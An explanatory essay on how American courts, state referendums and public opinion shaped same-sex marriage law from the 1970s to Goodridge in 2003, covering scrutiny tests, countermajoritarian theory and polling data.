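# Courts, referendums and majority opposition on the road to same-sex marriage

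## How American courts, ballots and public opinion bear on marriage law

No American state allowed same-sex marriage in 1993, when Hawaii's supreme court became the first to cast serious doubt on a law limiting marriage to a man and a woman. In 2003 Massachusetts's highest court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, and the country's first legal same-sex weddings took place there in May 2004. Over the next decade other courts, and later legislatures and voters, legalized same-sex marriage in more states, while voters in about thirty states added bans to their constitutions. In June 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a right to marry in every state. A month earlier Ireland had become the first country to adopt same-sex marriage by a national popular vote.

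Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage when the first rulings came, and most supported it by 2015. Defenders of the rulings say judges protected a minority when elections had not. Critics say a handful of lawyers took a decision about a basic institution away from citizens, and many add that persuasion would have brought a more settled result. AI designers face a similar dispute, because they could build a system that adopts the result of a popular vote on a contested moral question.

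### Who makes marriage law

Each state decides who may marry, how a couple gets a licence and how a marriage ends. Congress has a limited role, mainly deciding which marriages count for federal taxes and benefits. Marriage laws therefore varied by state. In May 2011, five states and the District of Columbia allowed same-sex marriage and most of the others specifically outlawed it, according to the Gallup polling report *For First Time, Majority of Americans Favor Legal Gay Marriage* (2011).

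Every state also has its own constitution, and the state's highest court has the last word on its meaning. This gave lawyers for same-sex couples a good reason to sue under state constitutions, because their opponents could not appeal a ruling that rested on the state constitution alone to the U.S. Supreme Court. Federal claims also looked unlikely to succeed. In *Baker v. Nelson* (1972), the Supreme Court had dismissed, without hearing argument, an appeal by two University of Minnesota students who wanted a marriage licence. Opponents of same-sex marriage were still citing that order forty years later, as the Stanford law professor Schacter notes in *Making Sense of the Marriage Debate* (2013).

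The federal constitution overrides state statutes and state constitutions. In the standard example from marriage law, *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law that made it a crime for a white person to marry a person of another race. The ruling also invalidated the bans of fifteen other states, including those in state constitutions.

Undoing a ruling under the federal constitution is very hard. Two-thirds of both chambers of Congress normally have to propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states have to ratify it. Otherwise, opponents must wait for the Supreme Court to overrule itself. Public opinion was too evenly divided to carry an amendment on marriage. In May 2004, 51% of Americans favored a federal amendment defining marriage as between a man and a woman, and 45% opposed it (Gallup, 2004). Four years later the split was 49% to 48%, according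 to Gallup's *CA Ruling on Same-Sex Marriage Bucks Majority View* (2008).

Americans' views on who should decide marriage law seem to have followed their views on same-sex marriage itself. PRRI, a research institute that polls on religion and politics, found in 2014 that 52% of Americans wanted the states to settle the question and 43% wanted a national decision. Six in ten opponents of same-sex marriage preferred the states, while 54% of supporters preferred a national decision. In 2006, opponents had preferred a national decision and supporters had preferred the states.

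### How voters can reverse a state court

When a court strikes down a marriage statute under the state constitution, opponents of the ruling cannot restore the statute by passing it again. They have to amend the constitution, which requires a popular vote in every state but Delaware, where legislators can amend it on their own. A proposed amendment usually reaches the ballot through a *legislative referral*, in which the legislature puts it there, or an *initiative*, in which citizens do so by gathering signatures. Many initiatives propose ordinary statutes, which cannot undo a constitutional ruling, but in the 2000s eighteen states also had some form of initiative for constitutional amendments.

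California is among the states where the constitution is easiest to amend. Sponsors of an amendment need signatures equal to 8% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and then a simple majority of those voting on the measure. The legislature has no say, and the process can take less than a year.

Massachusetts also lets citizens propose constitutional amendments by initiative, but the proposals must go through the legislature. Sponsors need fewer signatures (3% of the vote for governor). At least 50 of the 200 legislators, sitting in joint session, must then back the proposal in two successive legislatures before it goes to voters. An amendment that legislators propose needs a majority of the joint session both times.

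Iowa has no initiative process. Both chambers of the legislature must pass a constitutional amendment, then pass it again after an election, before it goes to voters. Hawaii also leaves proposals to the legislature but can move faster, since a two-thirds vote in each chamber in a single session is enough.

Popular anger at a court ruling could have much more effect in some states than in others. In California, a bare majority of voters in a single November election could reverse the court. In Iowa, the ruling's defenders could keep the question off the ballot for as long as they controlled one chamber of the legislature, whatever the polls showed.

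A *repeal vote* asks voters whether to strike down a law or constitutional provision that has already been enacted. Maine's people's veto applies to new statutes. Opponents have ninety days after the legislature adjourns to gather signatures equal to 10% of the vote for governor, and if they succeed, the law cannot take effect until the electorate has voted. A repeal vote can also serve supporters of same-sex marriage, as when a state asks voters to remove a ban that an earlier electorate added to the constitution.

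Voters in some states can remove the judges instead. In a *retention election*, a sitting judge faces no opponent, and voters decide only whether the judge should stay. Iowa's justices face this vote every eight years and California's every twelve, while judges in Massachusetts serve until seventy without facing voters. Removing a judge leaves the ruling in place but changes the outlook of the colleagues who remain. In 1986, Californians removed their chief justice, Rose Bird, and two other justices after a campaign that centered on the death penalty.

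### Rational basis and strict scrutiny

Nearly every law treats some people differently from others. Driving laws, for example, allow sixteen-year-olds to drive but not ten-year-olds. American judges distinguish permissible differences in treatment from forbidden ones by choosing how closely to scrutinize each law.

*Rational basis* is the weakest test, and most laws survive it. A law passes if it has a reasonable connection to a legitimate public purpose, and the challenger bears the burden of proof. In 1923 Congress banned the shipment between states of "filled milk", which is skim milk mixed with a fat other than milk fat. The Carolene Products company complained that the real aim was to protect established milk producers. According to the National Constitution Center's summary of the case, the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1938 because it was rationally related to public health and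 safety.

Under *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding test, the government must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Courts apply this test to distinctions by race, as in *Loving*. Virginia argued that its law punished both spouses equally, but the justices held that a racial classification needed a much stronger justification and found none. Federal courts use an intermediate test for distinctions by sex.

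The test a court chooses often nearly decides the case. In 1993 Hawaii's court held that the state's marriage law had to meet strict scrutiny. The ruling did not yet strike the law down, but Schacter observes that it made the law's defeat highly likely. Much of the later litigation was therefore about which test applies to laws that disadvantage gay people. Judges asked whether the group had historically faced discrimination, whether the trait affects a person's ability to contribute to society, whether people can change it, and whether the group has the political power to protect itself. The question about political power goes back to the filled-milk case.

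### Bickel's difficulty and the answer in footnote 4

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), Yale law professor Alexander Bickel stated what became the standard democratic objection to judicial review, the power of courts to set aside laws that conflict with a constitution. He called it "a counter-majoritarian force in our system". Voters choose legislators and can dismiss them, but federal judges hold office for life. When the Supreme Court strikes down a statute, he wrote, it "thwarts the will of representatives of the actual people of the here and now" (reprinted in The American Prospect, 2005), and the majority cannot win the law back through ordinary politics. Bickel did not want to abolish judicial review. He thought judges could justify it by standing for principle and choosing their moments carefully.

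The objection has less force against a state court, since voters can amend the state constitution and in many states can remove the judges. State courts can instead raise the opposite concern. Friedman (1998), in *The History of the Countermajoritarian Difficulty, Part One*, cites the legal scholar Steven Croley, who had asked why his colleagues worried so little about a "majoritarian difficulty", the problem of how judges who depend on elections can enforce a constitution against the people who elect them.

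Friedman also doubts that Bickel described the world correctly. Some political scientists, beginning with Robert Dahl in 1957, have argued that the Supreme Court seldom stays out of step with national lawmaking majorities for long. Other scholars deny that legislatures reliably carry out majority wishes, so a court that overrules a legislature may not be overruling the public. Friedman reports Einer Elhauge's reply that a flawed political process does not show that judges would do better. Dahl's account fits *Obergefell* well, because by then most Americans agreed with the result, but it fits the state rulings of 1993 to 2008 badly. Those courts were far ahead of national opinion, and the difficulty Bickel described applied to their rulings. Some scholars reject the whole debate; Chemerinsky (2012), in *It's Alexander Bickel's fault*, calls the effort to solve it misguided and impossible.

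The most influential answer to this objection predates it and appears in a footnote to the 1938 filled-milk opinion. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone had just told courts to leave economic laws alone, and in the fourth footnote he described when they might review laws more closely. The First Amendment Encyclopedia lists three situations: a law conflicts with the Bill of Rights, the political process has closed or is malfunctioning, or a law affects "discrete and insular minorities". Discrete means identifiable, and insular means cut off from the alliances that other groups use to protect themselves. Stone was tentative about the third situation, writing that prejudice against such minorities "may be" a condition that calls for more searching review.

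John Hart Ely turned the footnote into a theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He argued that the constitution mostly sets up a fair process and leaves disputed values to elections. Judges should act like referees, who step in when one side has an unfair advantage, not when the wrong side scores. In his view, the process fails when people in power block political change, for instance by restricting the vote, or when a majority keeps disadvantaging a minority out of hostility, even though members of that minority can vote. A court that corrects either failure is repairing democracy, so Bickel's charge against it is much weaker.

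By 2011 there had been enough litigation over whether Ely's theory covers gay men and lesbians for Schacter (2011), in *Ely at the Altar*, to examine the theory through the marriage cases alone. The argument that it does cover them starts from history. Within living memory every state had made sex between partners of the same sex a crime, and people who must hide cannot easily lobby or run for office. Gay men and lesbians are also few, so they can win a statewide vote on their rights only by persuading others.

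The case against treating gay and lesbian Americans as a politically powerless minority starts with what they had won. In mid-2011, by the count in Schacter's later article, six states and the District of Columbia had same-sex marriage, twelve more states offered domestic partnerships or civil unions (most or some of marriage's rights without the name), and twenty-one states included sexual orientation in their antidiscrimination statutes. These gains show that the group had political allies, although court rulings had brought about same-sex marriage in three of the six states. Erler (1986), in *Discrete and Insular Minorities*, rejects the premise of the *Carolene Products* footnote, arguing that American politics has no permanent majorities and that judges who sort citizens into fixed blocs risk creating the hostile majority they fear.

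I find neither count decisive, 

a fair-minded judge might say, and with reason, because Ely's test turns on why the majority voted as it did. Many opponents of same-sex marriage denied any hostility. They held that marriage exists to join men and women who may have children together, and that this belief was as legitimate a ground for a vote as any other. A referee who rejects that account has to judge the belief itself, and is then ruling on values after all. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, going further, rejects in general the claim that courts should have the final say on disputed rights. Shannon Minter, who argued for same-sex couples before California's supreme court, took the opposite line in *The Great Divorce* (2010): the lawsuits were themselves a demand for democratic inclusion, so setting them against democracy misdescribes them.

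### What Americans told pollsters, 1988 to 2015

Two long series track national opinion. The General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago conducts mainly in person, asked people whether they agreed that "Homosexual couples should have the right to marry one another", and let them answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed. Gallup asked by telephone whether the law should recognize such marriages as valid, "with the same rights as traditional marriages", and offered no middle answer. The General Social Survey figures up to 2010 come from Smith (2011), *Public Attitudes toward Homosexuality*, those for 2012 and 2014 from the AP-NORC Center's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights*, and the Gallup figures from the trend tables in Gallup (2025).

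| Series | Year | Support | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 1988 | 11% | ±2.2 to ±3.1 |
| | 2004 | 30% | same range |
| | 2006 | 35% | same range |
| | 2008 | 39% | same range |
| | 2010 | 46% | same range |
| | 2012 | 48% | same range |
| | 2014 | 56% | same range |
| Gallup | 1996 (March) | 27% | not stated |
| | 2004 (May) | 42% | ±5 |
| | 2008 (May) | 40% | ±5 |
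| | 2011 (May) | 53% | ±4 |
| | 2015 (May) | 60% | ±4 |

The margin of error range for the General Social Survey is the AP-NORC Center's general figure. The margin is wider in years with smaller samples, such as 2004, when only 1,211 people answered the marriage question.

Gallup first found majority support for same-sex marriage in 2011, and the General Social Survey did in 2014, partly because the General Social Survey offers a middle option. In its 2010 survey, 46% agreed and 40% disagreed, with the rest in between or unsure. Support in Gallup's polls slipped to a 48–48 tie in December 2011 but has been at least 50% in every reading since May 2012. It later peaked at 71% and was 65% in May 2026, as Newsday (2026) reported.

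The 2004 figures need more care, since that year saw the first legal weddings and a wave of state bans. Gallup's 42% support is twelve points above the General Social Survey's 30%. The Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion on Gay Marriage* gives 29% in favor and 60% against for the same year. Gallup had found 33% support in March 2004 and presented the May result as an increase. But its later trend tables list the March poll separately, among polls that asked no questions about gay rights before the one on marriage. Question order also affected the May result. Support was 42% among people who heard the marriage question before one on civil unions, and 35% among those who heard it after. Changes in the questionnaire probably caused some of the apparent rise in spring 2004. Opponents outnumbered supporters that year by closer to two to one than Gallup's 55% to 42% implies.

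The wording seems to have mattered less. Gallup asked about marriages "between homosexuals" until 2005 and then switched to "same-sex couples". In 2006 it asked each half of its sample one version and found 39% and 42% support, a difference well within the margin of error.

By 2008 the General Social Survey and Gallup give similar figures for support for same-sex marriage, at 39% and 40%. The General Social Survey did not ask about it between 1988 and 2004, and before 2003 Gallup asked only in 1996, 1999 and 2000, so neither shows how opinion moved in the months after Hawaii's 1993 ruling.

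National percentages are also an imperfect guide to state ballots, which count only the people who turn out. In 2008 support was highest in the East and the West, while solid majorities in the Midwest and the South opposed same-sex marriage. Opponents also seemed to give the issue more weight when voting. Gallup found that 26% of them would back only candidates who shared their view, against 2% of supporters. Legislators therefore had more to fear from opponents than the 56% to 40% split alone would suggest. By May 2015 the gap had narrowed to 37% of opponents against 21% of supporters, according to Gallup's *Record-High 60% of Americans Support Same-Sex Marriage* (2015).

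## Hawaii, Vermont and the Defense of Marriage Act, 1991 to 2000

In 1969, during his first semester of law school at the University of Minnesota, Jack Baker noticed that the state's marriage statutes did not expressly forbid two men to marry. He and his partner, Michael McConnell, applied for a licence in Minneapolis in May 1970, and the county clerk, Gerald Nelson, refused them. McConnell then lost a job offer from the university's libraries because of the publicity, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Baker v. Nelson*. The couple sued anyway, with little support from other gay activists, many of whom wanted liberation from straight society and saw no reason to fight for one of its institutions.

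Minnesota's supreme court unanimously rejected Baker and McConnell's suit in October 1971. In *Baker v. Nelson*, Peterson (1971) gave the word "marriage" its ordinary meaning and found nothing in the federal constitution to change it. He wrote that the union of a man and a woman to bear and raise children was "as old as the book of Genesis", and that due process did not authorize judges to restructure it. Baker and McConnell had pointed out that the state never asked a man and a woman whether they could or would have children. Peterson conceded that the distinction might be "theoretically imperfect" but held that an imperfect law could still be constitutional. He also clearly distinguished a restriction based on race, as in *Loving*, from one based on sex.

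At the time, the U.S. Supreme Court had to rule on appeals of this kind. Its 1972 dismissal of the couple's appeal "for want of a substantial federal question" therefore counted as a decision that lower courts had to follow.

McConnell had meanwhile adopted Baker, who took the name Pat Lyn McConnell. McConnell then applied alone for a marriage licence in a different county, where the clerk did not ask about Pat Lyn's sex. A Methodist minister married the two men six weeks before the Minnesota ruling. The Minnesota Historical Society calls this the first legal same-sex marriage in the United States, though its legal status stayed in dispute for decades.

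### Why the movement's lawyers stayed out of Hawaii

Three couples applied for marriage licences in Hawaii on December 17, 1990: Ninia Baehr and Genora Dancel, Tammy Rodrigues and Antoinette Pregil, and Pat Lagon and Joseph Melillo. The state health department turned them down, and in May 1991 they sued under Hawaii's constitution, represented by a private attorney, Dan Foley. Lambda Legal, the best-known gay rights law organization, and the American Civil Liberties Union declined invitations to join. Most leaders of the gay rights movement opposed the suit, as the political scientist Thomas Keck recounts in *Beyond Backlash* (2009).

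Some gay rights advocates objected to marriage itself. In a 1989 essay, Lambda's legal director, Paula Ettelbrick, wrote that she feared marriage would press lesbians and gay men to live like everyone else and would leave people in other kinds of relationships worse off. In a companion essay, Lambda's executive director, Thomas Stoddard, argued that gay organizations should seek the right to marry, though he knew of none of any size that had made it a goal.

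Others wanted marriage but thought it was out of reach. Few Americans supported same-sex marriage at the time. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court had upheld a Georgia law against sodomy, and around half the states still made sex between two men or two women a crime. Lawyers who expected to lose also had to consider that the loss would become a precedent.

These strategists were wrong about Hawaii's judges but right about its voters, and scholars still argue over whether the suit did the movement more harm than good. Lambda came to support the suit fairly soon, filing a brief for the couples in 1993 and later joining as their counsel, according to Lambda Legal's *Baehr v. Miike*.

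### *Baehr v. Lewin*, step by step

A trial judge dismissed the suit in October 1991, before hearing any evidence. The couples appealed, and on May 5, 1993, Hawaii's supreme court revived the case in *Baehr v. Lewin*. Levinson (1993) wrote the main opinion, which only the chief justice joined. It was therefore a plurality opinion, meaning that it had more support than any other opinion on the winning side but not a majority of the court.

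Levinson first rejected one of the couples' two main claims, that the privacy clause of Hawaii's constitution gave them a fundamental right to marry. The clause's drafters had modelled it on federal privacy cases, so he looked to those cases and found that the U.S. Supreme Court had always meant marriage between a man and a woman when it called marriage a fundamental right. He could recognize a new fundamental right only if it was rooted in the "traditions and collective conscience of our people". That test gave heavy weight to what most people had long believed about marriage, and he did not think same-sex marriage met it.

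The couples also claimed that the state had denied them equal protection. Levinson reasoned that marriage is a legal status only the state can confer, and he listed fourteen benefits that came with it, including tax deductions, inheritance rights and the right to sue over a spouse's wrongful death. The state replied that it had not excluded the couples from anything, because marriage by definition joins a man and a woman. Levinson called this argument circular and noted that Virginia's courts had once defended the ban on interracial marriage in much the same way, on the theory that God had placed the races on separate continents.

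Levinson held that the marriage law classified people by sex. Dancel could have married Baehr if Dancel had been a man, so the state was refusing her a licence because she was a woman. Judge Walter Heen wrote in dissent that the law treated men and women alike, since neither could marry someone of their own sex. Levinson answered that Virginia had tried the same defence in *Loving* and lost.

I

think Heen had a better point than this reply allows, a critic of the ruling could say, since Virginia's law existed to keep one race above another and few people believed that marriage laws existed to keep one sex above the other. But Levinson had something in Hawaii that the justices in *Loving* did not have for sex. The state's constitution forbids sex discrimination by name, in two separate clauses.

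Levinson also relied on those clauses to apply strict scrutiny. He traced the milder federal test for sex classifications to *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), a case about military benefits. Four justices had wanted strict scrutiny, but three others held back because they did not want to pre-empt the states' vote on a federal equal rights amendment. That amendment failed, but Hawaii had adopted its own, so Levinson saw no reason to hold back there.

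The plurality therefore sent the case back for a trial at which the state would have to justify its marriage law. Judge James Burns cast the third vote for a trial, but he wanted evidence on whether sexual orientation is "biologically fated". If it was, he thought the constitution's ban on sex discrimination would probably cover it. When the state asked for clarification, the court confirmed on May 27 that strict scrutiny would apply.

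Levinson based his argument on sex discrimination, so it would have applied equally to two heterosexual women who wanted to marry. He therefore did not have to decide whether gay people were a politically powerless minority, and he avoided the dispute over political power that began with the *Carolene Products* footnote. The trial judge had found that they were not powerless, but Levinson set that finding aside because the judge had heard no evidence for it. Heen still objected that the legislature, which "can express the will of the populace", should decide who received the benefits of marriage. Levinson denied that he was legislating, because he was applying clauses already in the constitution. Hawaii's voters had approved the state's equal rights amendment, though few of them can have expected it to apply to marriage licences.

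The legislature passed a bill defining marriage as between a man and a woman, and the governor signed it in June 1994. In the bill, legislators also accused the court of encroaching on their work, according to an editor's note to *Baehr v. Lewin*, a student article in a law journal. But the law was an ordinary statute, and the suit went ahead.

### The 1996 trial over child-rearing

The trial, by then called *Baehr v. Miike* after a new health director, opened in Honolulu in September 1996. The state had listed several interests, including public finances and the recognition of Hawaii marriages elsewhere, but most of its evidence concerned children. Its lawyers argued that, other things being equal, a child does best with its own mother and father, or at least with a married man and woman.

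The state called four experts, but the Hawaii First Circuit Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (1996) shows that three of them did little to help its case. Kyle Pruett, a psychiatrist, had followed fifteen families in which fathers did most of the early care. He testified that mothers and fathers each contribute something distinctive, and that same-sex marriages were more likely to provide "a more burdened nurturing domain". But he also said that these distinctive contributions were small compared with what parents give together, and that same-sex couples should be able to adopt.

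The sociologist David Eggebeen compared same-sex couples with step-families, whose children he thought did no better than the children of single parents. But he agreed that children of same-sex couples would benefit if their families had the tax, inheritance and support rights of marriage. The psychologist Thomas Merrill had no opinion on how children raised by same-sex couples would turn out.

The fourth expert, Richard Williams, attacked the research on gay and lesbian parents, saying that the nine studies he had picked used small, unrepresentative samples and poorly matched comparison groups. Judge Kevin Chang did not believe him, because Williams thought modern psychology was beyond repair and doubted the value of social science in general. Williams had also testified that there was no scientific proof of evolution.

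Williams was a poor witness, but his criticism of the studies had merit. Charlotte Patterson, a psychologist who testified for the couples, agreed that the lesbian mothers in her first study, which covered 37 families, did not represent American mothers. Her second study covered 80 families who had conceived through the same sperm bank, 55 headed by lesbian mothers and 25 by heterosexual parents. The children were developing normally, and their parents' sexual orientation did little to predict how well they did. Samples of this size could reveal a large disadvantage but could easily miss a modest one.

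Under strict scrutiny, that uncertainty counted against the state. Chang accepted that a home with a child's mother and father was "a less burdened environment", but he ruled for the couples on December 3 because the state had not shown that letting them marry would harm children. Same-sex couples in Hawaii were already raising children, and refusing the couples a licence did not give those children a mother and a father. Chang thought the children might benefit if the couples could marry. The state's evidence would very probably have been enough under rational basis review. The Los Angeles Times' *Hawaii Ruling Lifts Ban on Marriage of Same-Sex Couples* reported that few legal experts had expected the state to meet the higher standard.

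Opponents had some reason to feel that the trial had missed their main concern. Many cared most about what the change would do to marriage as an institution, and Chang called the state's evidence on that question "meager" and the record inadequate. This was largely the state's fault, because it had the burden of proof and offered little evidence. Chang put his order on hold while the state appealed, so no couple married.

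### Congress and the Supreme Court in 1996

By then Congress had acted. Under the constitution's full faith and credit clause, each state generally honors the public acts and court judgments of the others. Supporters of a federal law warned that couples would marry in Hawaii, return home and demand recognition. States had long refused to recognize some out-of-state marriages that violated their own policies, but nobody could be sure how courts would rule. Representative Bob Barr of Georgia and two other Republicans introduced the Defense of Marriage Act in May 1996. Democracy Now! reported that month that thirty-three states had already taken up bills of their own.

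Under section 2 of the Defense of Marriage Act, no state had to recognize a same-sex marriage from another state. Section 3 defined marriage for all federal purposes as "only a legal union between one man and one woman", so a same-sex couple with a valid state marriage could not have filed joint federal tax returns or received Social Security survivors' benefits or a spouse's visa. The Supreme Court struck down section 3 in *United States v. Windsor* (2013).

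In its report on the bill, the House Judiciary Committee listed four government interests behind it. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Defense of Marriage Act*, three were defending traditional marriage, defending traditional notions of morality, and protecting state sovereignty and democratic self-government. The fourth was saving public money. Sponsors also said the Act made explicit what federal law had always assumed.

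The self-government argument was serious, because a few judges in Honolulu, interpreting a constitution that no one outside Hawaii had voted on, might have changed marriage law in Georgia. But the argument supports section 2 much better than section 3, which would have denied federal recognition even if Hawaii's own voters had approved same-sex marriage.

Representative Neil Abercrombie of Hawaii, in *Intrusion and Unconstitutional* (1996), asked whether anyone could name a married couple whose union the Defense of Marriage Act would strengthen. In October 1996, shortly before the election, the lawyer Hoskins (1996) called the bill a brilliant strategy to make President Clinton and congressional Democrats look out of touch, and proposed renaming it the "Defense of Incumbents Act".

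The House passed the Defense of Marriage Act by 342 to 67 and the Senate by 85 to 14, as Butler records in the *New York University Law Review*. Majorities of both parties supported it in each chamber, so if the bill was meant as a trap for Democrats, most of them avoided it. Clinton, who had said he opposed same-sex marriage, signed the Act in the middle of the night on September 21. He said nobody should treat it as an excuse for discrimination.

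The vote was popular. A USA Today poll cited in the National Catholic Register's *Defense of Marriage Act Moves Ahead* had found that 67% of Americans opposed same-sex marriage. But people who opposed same-sex marriage did not always oppose other gay rights. On the day the Senate passed the Act, it came within one vote of passing a ban on job discrimination against gay people.

In May 1996, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled voters on a different gay rights question. Denver, Boulder and Aspen had banned discrimination based on sexual orientation, and in 1992 about 53% of Colorado voters approved Amendment 2, a state constitutional amendment that cancelled those protections and barred new ones. The justices struck it down by six to three in *Romer v. Evans*.

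Justice Anthony Kennedy applied rational basis review rather than strict scrutiny, and held that Amendment 2 failed even that test because it was so broad that only hostility toward gay people seemed to explain it. Other Coloradans who wanted protection from discrimination could ask a city council or the legislature, while gay people would first have to amend the state constitution. Ely's theory fits this case well, since the majority had changed the rules of politics for one group. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia called a statewide vote the "most democratic of procedures" and described the amendment as a modest attempt to preserve traditional sexual morals against a politically influential minority.

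*Romer* was not about marriage, but it limited what voters could do. Keck thinks opponents of gay rights would otherwise have copied Amendment 2 in other states. Colorado's legislature later passed the kind of protections the amendment had forbidden. Because the ruling rested on the federal Constitution, Colorado's voters could not reverse it the way Hawaii's voters could reverse *Baehr*.

### The 1998 votes in Hawaii and Alaska

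In 1997, Hawaii's legislators compromised by proposing a constitutional amendment and passing the Reciprocal Beneficiaries Act, which offered some of the rights of marriage to pairs of adults who could not legally marry each other, including same-sex couples and close relatives. According to Keck, the law gave same-sex couples more rights than they had anywhere else in the country at the time. He argues that *Baehr* made the law possible, because partnership benefits, which had seemed radical before the ruling, seemed moderate once same-sex marriage was a real possibility.

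The amendment read, "The legislature shall have the power to reserve marriage to opposite-sex couples." It gave the decision to legislators rather than banning same-sex marriage itself. They had already limited marriage to a man and a woman by statute and could lift that limit by passing another one. Voters who only thought that judges should stay out of the matter could reasonably vote yes, but in practice a yes vote kept the ban in place.

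On November 3, 1998, 285,384 people voted yes and 117,827 voted no. Reports of the result differ because of another 9,309 ballots that were blank or invalid on this question. Support was 71% of those who chose yes or no, and 69% if the other ballots count in the total. Either figure is close to the national level of opposition to same-sex marriage in the polls of 1996. Lambda Legal complains that opponents from other states spent millions of dollars on the campaign, but the margin was so wide that I

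t is hard to believe money decided it.

In December 1999, the Hawaii Supreme Court reversed Chang's judgment in *Baehr v. Miike*. The amendment had exempted the marriage statute from the state's equal protection clause, so the couples' claim failed after more than eight years. Hawaii's legislature legalized same-sex marriage in 2013, and voters removed the amendment in 2024.

Alaska voted on the same day. In February 1998 a state trial judge had ruled that choosing a life partner was a fundamental right and that the state needed a compelling reason to limit it. Without waiting for an appeal, legislators put an amendment on the ballot under which a valid marriage "may exist only between one man and one woman", and about 68% of voters approved it. Unlike Hawaii's amendment, Alaska's was itself a ban, so the legislature could not undo it without another popular vote.

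Most states acted by statute. By the end of 1999 more than thirty had passed laws against same-sex marriage, according to Keck, although no state had yet issued a licence under a court ruling. Californians added theirs by initiative in March 2000, when Proposition 22 passed with about 61% of the vote. It provided that "only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized in California". State law already defined marriage as between a man and a woman, but supporters worried that California would have to recognize same-sex marriages from elsewhere. Proposition 22 was an ordinary statute, not a constitutional amendment, so California's courts remained free to review it.

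### Vermont's civil unions

*Baehr* had encouraged activists in Vermont to organize, and in 1997 three same-sex couples there sued for marriage licences. Vermont was a promising place to sue because its constitution takes years to amend. Two successive legislatures must approve a proposal before voters see it, and the process can begin only once every four years. Opponents therefore could not reverse a ruling at the next election, as opponents in Hawaii and Alaska had.

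In *Baker v. State*, decided in December 1999, Vermont's supreme court ruled for the couples. The state had argued that its marriage law promoted the link between having children and raising them. Chief Justice Jeffrey Amestoy replied that many married couples never have children, and many same-sex couples were raising children. Baker and McConnell had earlier lost with the same argument about imperfect fit. Amestoy relied on a clause in Vermont's constitution that says government exists for the common benefit of the people and not for the advantage of any one group. He thought the clause called for a single, more flexible test instead of a choice between rational basis and strict scrutiny.

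Amestoy's unusual remedy required the state to give same-sex couples the benefits and protections of marriage, but let the legislature choose between marriage itself and an equivalent status. Justice Denise Johnson wanted the court to order the state to issue marriage licences at once, and she reasoned, as Levinson had, that the law discriminated by sex. Amestoy was wary of going that far, and quoted the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that judicial answers may be counterproductive even when they are right.

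Legislators then had to choose between two options that many of their constituents disliked. In April 2000 they passed a bill creating civil unions with every right that married couples had under state law, and Governor Howard Dean signed it. Vermont was the first state to offer civil unions. Because of the Defense of Marriage Act, the unions brought no federal benefits, and other states were not clearly required to recognize them.

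Signs reading "Take Back Vermont" went up across the state that summer. In November voters removed an unusually large number of incumbents, including some who had backed the civil unions law, and Republicans won control of the state's House of Representatives. But Dean won re-election, Democrats kept the state Senate, and the law survived. Repealing it would have taken control of the whole legislature or a new constitution. The reaction was stronger elsewhere. Six more states banned same-sex marriage after the Vermont ruling, and in November 2000 Nebraskans put a ban in their constitution that also covered civil unions.

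Supporters still drew encouragement from Vermont. Mary Bonauto, a lawyer for the Boston organization Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders, had helped argue the Vermont couples' case. In 2001 she filed another in Massachusetts, where, as in Vermont, amending the constitution to overturn a ruling would take years.

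## Massachusetts: the Goodridge ruling and the popular vote that never came

Bonauto filed the Massachusetts suit in April 2001 for seven couples whom city and town clerks had turned away that spring. Gloria Bailey and Linda Davies had been together for thirty years. David Wilson and Robert Compton had cared for Wilson's mother in their home until she died. Hillary and Julie Goodridge, for whom the case is named, were raising a five-year-old daughter. Three of the other couples also had children.

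A trial judge ruled for the state in May 2002. He thought legislators could reasonably limit marriage to couples who were, at least in theory, able to conceive. The couples appealed directly to the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, which ruled for them four to three on November 18, 2003.

### How the ban failed the weakest test

In the main opinion in *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* (2003), Chief Justice Margaret Marshall agreed with the state that its marriage statute covered only a man and a woman, so the couples could win only under the state constitution. She did not decide whether strict scrutiny applied, because she thought the law failed even rational basis review.

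Her version of that test was tougher than the usual one. She asked whether an impartial lawmaker could believe that the law served a public purpose "that transcends the harm" to the people it disadvantaged. That wording came from a 1985 concurring opinion by U.S. Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens, and it meant weighing the couples' losses from the start.

The state's lawyers argued that marriage provides a favorable setting for procreation. Marshall replied that Massachusetts did not ask applicants whether they could or would have children, did not treat infertility as grounds for divorce, and allowed people to marry on their deathbeds. Baker and McConnell had made much the same argument as Marshall's in Minnesota, without success.

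The state's lawyers also said that children do best with a parent of each sex. Marshall asked how the ban would produce more such homes, and the state had no evidence that refusing licences to same-sex couples led more men and women to marry and have children. It also conceded that same-sex couples could be "excellent" parents. The ban left those couples' children without protections that other children had, such as predictable rules on support and custody if their parents separated.

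The state's remaining argument was that limiting marriage to opposite-sex couples saved money, because same-sex partners depended on each other less and so needed marital benefits less. Marshall pointed out that several of the plaintiffs supported children or elderly parents, and that a husband and wife received the benefits whether or not either depended on the other.

Having rejected all three of the state's justifications, she concluded that the ban appeared to be rooted in prejudice. Justice John Greaney voted with her but would have relied on sex discrimination, as Levinson had in Hawaii.

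### The dissenters' case for the legislature

Justices Francis Spina, Martha Sosman and Robert Cordy each wrote a dissent. Sosman and Cordy had considerable sympathy for the couples. Sosman wrote that there was "much to be said" for the view that the exclusion was cruelly unfair, and Cordy called the couples' case for change powerfully reasoned, but both objected to judges making the change.

Sosman compared the law to a subsidy for a proven heating technology. She argued that no court would call it irrational for a legislature to refuse the same subsidy to a promising but untested rival. Researchers had not yet been able to follow many children of same-sex couples into adulthood, so in her view legislators could wait for better evidence.

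Cordy made the fullest argument about marriage itself. In his view, birth identifies a child's mother, but nothing comparable identifies the father, and marriage ties him to the child. If the state stopped connecting marriage with procreation, he thought, men and women might come to see marriage as unnecessary for having children. He believed legislators could reasonably worry about this even if the judges did not. He also noted that when voters adopted the state's equal rights amendment in 1976, an official commission had told them it would have no effect on same-sex marriage.

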